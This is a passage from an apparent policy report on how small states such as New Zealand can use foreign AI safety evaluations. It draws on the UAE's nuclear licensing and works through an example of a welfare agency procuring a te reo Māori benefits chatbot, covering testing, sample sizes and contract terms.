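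These powers don't require developers to obtain a licence before release. Malta can ask for an evaluation but can't order one, and it still makes most decisions about how its own hospitals and schools use AI. Legal power also doesn't guarantee technical leadership. Adan and colleagues classed the AI Office's role in the network's July 2025 exercise, before the enforcement powers began, as running tests that others had designed. New Zealand, which is outside the EU, might benefit if a developer fixed a model everywhere to satisfy EU regulators, but the developer could instead make the change only for European customers.

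In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found evidence of activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. They proposed an institute for the whole continent that would test locally developed models, study regional risks and help governments and regulators manage them. It would also try to obtain enough advanced computing to evaluate frontier models. Separately, they called for tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members.

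The forum's bargaining role may be the most valuable part of the plan for a very small state. A developer can ignore a request from Malawi more easily than one from 55 governments. The cost-sharing described above also suits languages that cross borders, such as Swahili. But the recommendation for the institute includes neither a budget nor a host country, and without reliable funding the institute would be as short-lived as the projects that depend on credits. A continental office could also reproduce the division of labour seen in the joint exercises.

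Britain's offer is looser than either. In April 2026 its technology secretary proposed working with other "middle powers" to share research and experience in evaluating models and to build capabilities together (Kendall, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, 2026). Reuters named France, Germany and Canada as examples (*UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The first promised product was the network's best-practice guide, which the AI Security Institute says members completed in time for their July meeting in Seoul.

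A later agreement with Canada suggests what a close partner can expect. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and for sharing sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate. The two governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, so it could reasonably ask for similar terms, though it would need someone able to read the reports.

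What Britain can share still depends on what developers and the US government let it see, as the autumn dispute over access showed. Middle powers also find it difficult to build something separate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how Japan, South Korea and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The EU joined despite France's initial opposition. The paper concludes that aligning with a framework convened in Washington remains the default where middle powers have not built their own.

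### How the Emirates licensed a Korean reactor

The United Arab Emirates relied on a foreign safety review for nuclear power while it built its own regulator. It set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009, and in December of that year it chose a South Korean consortium to build four APR1400 reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast. The builders based Barakah on an existing project, called the reference plant, which was units 3 and 4 at Shin-Kori in South Korea.

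The Emirati authority took account of the Korean regulator's earlier review of Shin-Kori and concentrated its own effort on what was different at Barakah, such as the hot climate, the warm seawater used for cooling and Emirati legal requirements. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it also required the future operator to reassess the design. It received the application for the first two units in December 2010 and granted a construction licence about a year and a half later, in July 2012. An agency founded only three years before could hardly have reviewed a reactor design from scratch in that time.

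Despite this reliance, the authority had many experts. Its first director-general had been a senior official at the American nuclear regulator, and it hired other experienced foreigners and outside consultancies while it trained Emiratis. It also placed inspectors at the site. The authority took five years, from 2015 to 2020, to decide on the operator's application for a licence to run the first reactor.

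In 2013 South Korean investigators found that suppliers had falsified test certificates for safety-related cables in several reactors. The owner had to replace control cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4, and unit 3 did not enter commercial operation until December 2016, more than four years after the Emirates had licensed construction of its copies. However good the Korean design review was, it could not have revealed a forged certificate for a part, so the Emirates needed its own inspectors for that.

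Much of this also applies to AI. A ministry can name the exact version that the foreign institute tested, list every way its own system differs, and focus on those differences. It can keep the final decision for itself and examine what the vendor delivers instead of assuming that it matches the tested version.

The timing of reactor reviews does not carry over to AI, where a regulator needs short, repeatable reviews more than long ones. A reactor design stays much the same for decades, while a vendor can replace an AI model or its instructions, filters or tools within months, sometimes without telling the customer. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, the newest models at the end of an eighteen-month review could complete tasks about 14 times as long as the newest models could at the start.

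The Emirates also had two advantages that few relying states share: plenty of money and, like South Africa's medicines regulator, the power to refuse a licence. A small state has a weaker version of this power when it is the customer, because it can refuse to buy.

### Whether a thin team is worth having

Critics can argue that these halfway arrangements are still too expensive for the states that need them most. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so a team of four specialists would be a large addition to its public service, and any Tuvaluan with the right skills could earn far more abroad. If the government makes only two decisions a year that the team could improve, the team would save NZ$360,000 but cost NZ$800,000.

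Another form of the criticism is that the team would be affordable but symbolic. Ministers could announce an institute, send its director to conferences and keep buying AI as before. Australia's institute has no statutory powers, and a smaller institute modelled on it would probably have less influence over its own government. A symbolic team can even do harm. If it repeats a favourable British result in a national statement, a hospital may think that two bodies have examined the model when only one has.

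The first criticism is correct for some states. A government with few decisions to improve would do better to give an existing procurement or cyber security official part-time responsibility, borrow a neighbour's contract terms and keep its precautions when in doubt. It can also refuse to let an AI agent act on important systems, which is somewhat less convenient but requires no expertise in evaluation.

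A team is symbolic if it cannot stop or change anything. A government can guard against this by giving the team a formal role in a particular process, for example by requiring its advice before any agency gives an AI agent access to personal records. After a year, officials can list the purchases that the team changed. If there are none, either the foreign results already suited local conditions or nobody listened to the team, and the government should find out which before it renews the budget.

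### Buying a chatbot for speakers of te reo Māori

Suppose a New Zealand welfare agency wants a chatbot that explains benefits in te reo Māori and English, and a vendor has built one on a foreign frontier model. The chatbot won't be able to access personal records or change payments, which rules out many of the worst possible failures before any testing.

The agency should first write down which mistakes it will not accept. These might include inventing an entitlement, telling an eligible person they do not qualify, and failing to refer someone in danger to a human. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends fixing and retesting any failure of this kind, however good the overall score. For ordinary errors, it suggests comparing the system with, for example, human staff doing the same job.

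Then the agency can sort the foreign evidence.

| Foreign evidence | What the agency should do with it |
|---|---|
| A warning that the model is easy to jailbreak | Accept it, and assume that it applies in te reo Māori too |
| A warning that the model obeys instructions hidden in text | Accept it, and keep the chatbot away from personal records |
| A clean safety result in English | Use it for English, if the version and filters match |
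| A clean result averaged over other languages | Do not rely on it for te reo Māori |
| Scores for hacking or biology | Pass them to security officials, since they hardly affect this purchase |

The agency should put most of its questions to the vendor, which has a reason to answer because it wants the contract. The agency needs to know which model and version the chatbot uses, what instructions and filters it runs with, whether the vendor can change any of these without notice, and where the vendor keeps the conversations. If the vendor can't name the version, the agency can't match the product to any foreign test.

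The agency should send the foreign evaluator a short letter asking how many questions the test contained and in which languages, whether the filters were on, how often human reviewers agreed with the automatic scoring, and whether the developer could have blocked publication. It should also ask what the evaluator has withheld and whether a government can see it in confidence. The evaluator may be too busy to reply, but the letter takes little effort to write.

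For the local test, the agency should use the chatbot with the same filters and sources of information as the public would. Fluent speakers could write 300 questions. Two hundred might be ordinary enquiries based on real ones with the names removed, including regional vocabulary and sentences that mix the two languages. The other hundred could be attempts to obtain harmful or false answers, requests for other people's personal details, and messages from people in distress. Asking the same questions in English would help show whether a mistake comes from the language or from the agency's own information.

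Two fluent reviewers should mark every te reo Māori answer. For the ordinary questions, they should also mark answers from the agency's staff without knowing which came from the chatbot. The reviewers should also decide what counts as a bad answer, or they will be in the same position as the Kenyan team in the joint exercise. If each question takes 15 minutes to write and each reviewer takes five minutes to mark each of the chatbot's answers, writing takes 75 hours and marking takes 50. The total is 125 hours, or about three weeks for one person. Marking the staff's answers and the English ones would add a few more. The agency would spend very little on computing.

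If the chatbot makes no unacceptable mistakes in 300 questions, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50,000 conversations a year, that would mean as many as 500 mistakes, and perhaps more if real users ask harder questions than those in the test. If it gets 88% of the 200 ordinary questions right, the margin of error is about four and a half percentage points either way, so the agency couldn't claim that staff who scored 90% were better. After a good result, the agency could sensibly start with one region, show users how to reach a person and have somebody read a sample of conversations every week.

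The contract should require the vendor to announce changes and let the agency go back to the previous version. The agency should test again whenever the vendor changes the model, the instructions, the filters or the tools, benefit rules change, or a foreign institute reports a new way around the safeguards. The agency should keep some test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train later models on them.

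For small changes, 60 of the questions may be enough. If an update caused unacceptable mistakes in 5% of conversations, 60 questions would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be only about 45%, so the agency should run all 300 questions again when the vendor replaces the model and before renewing the contract.
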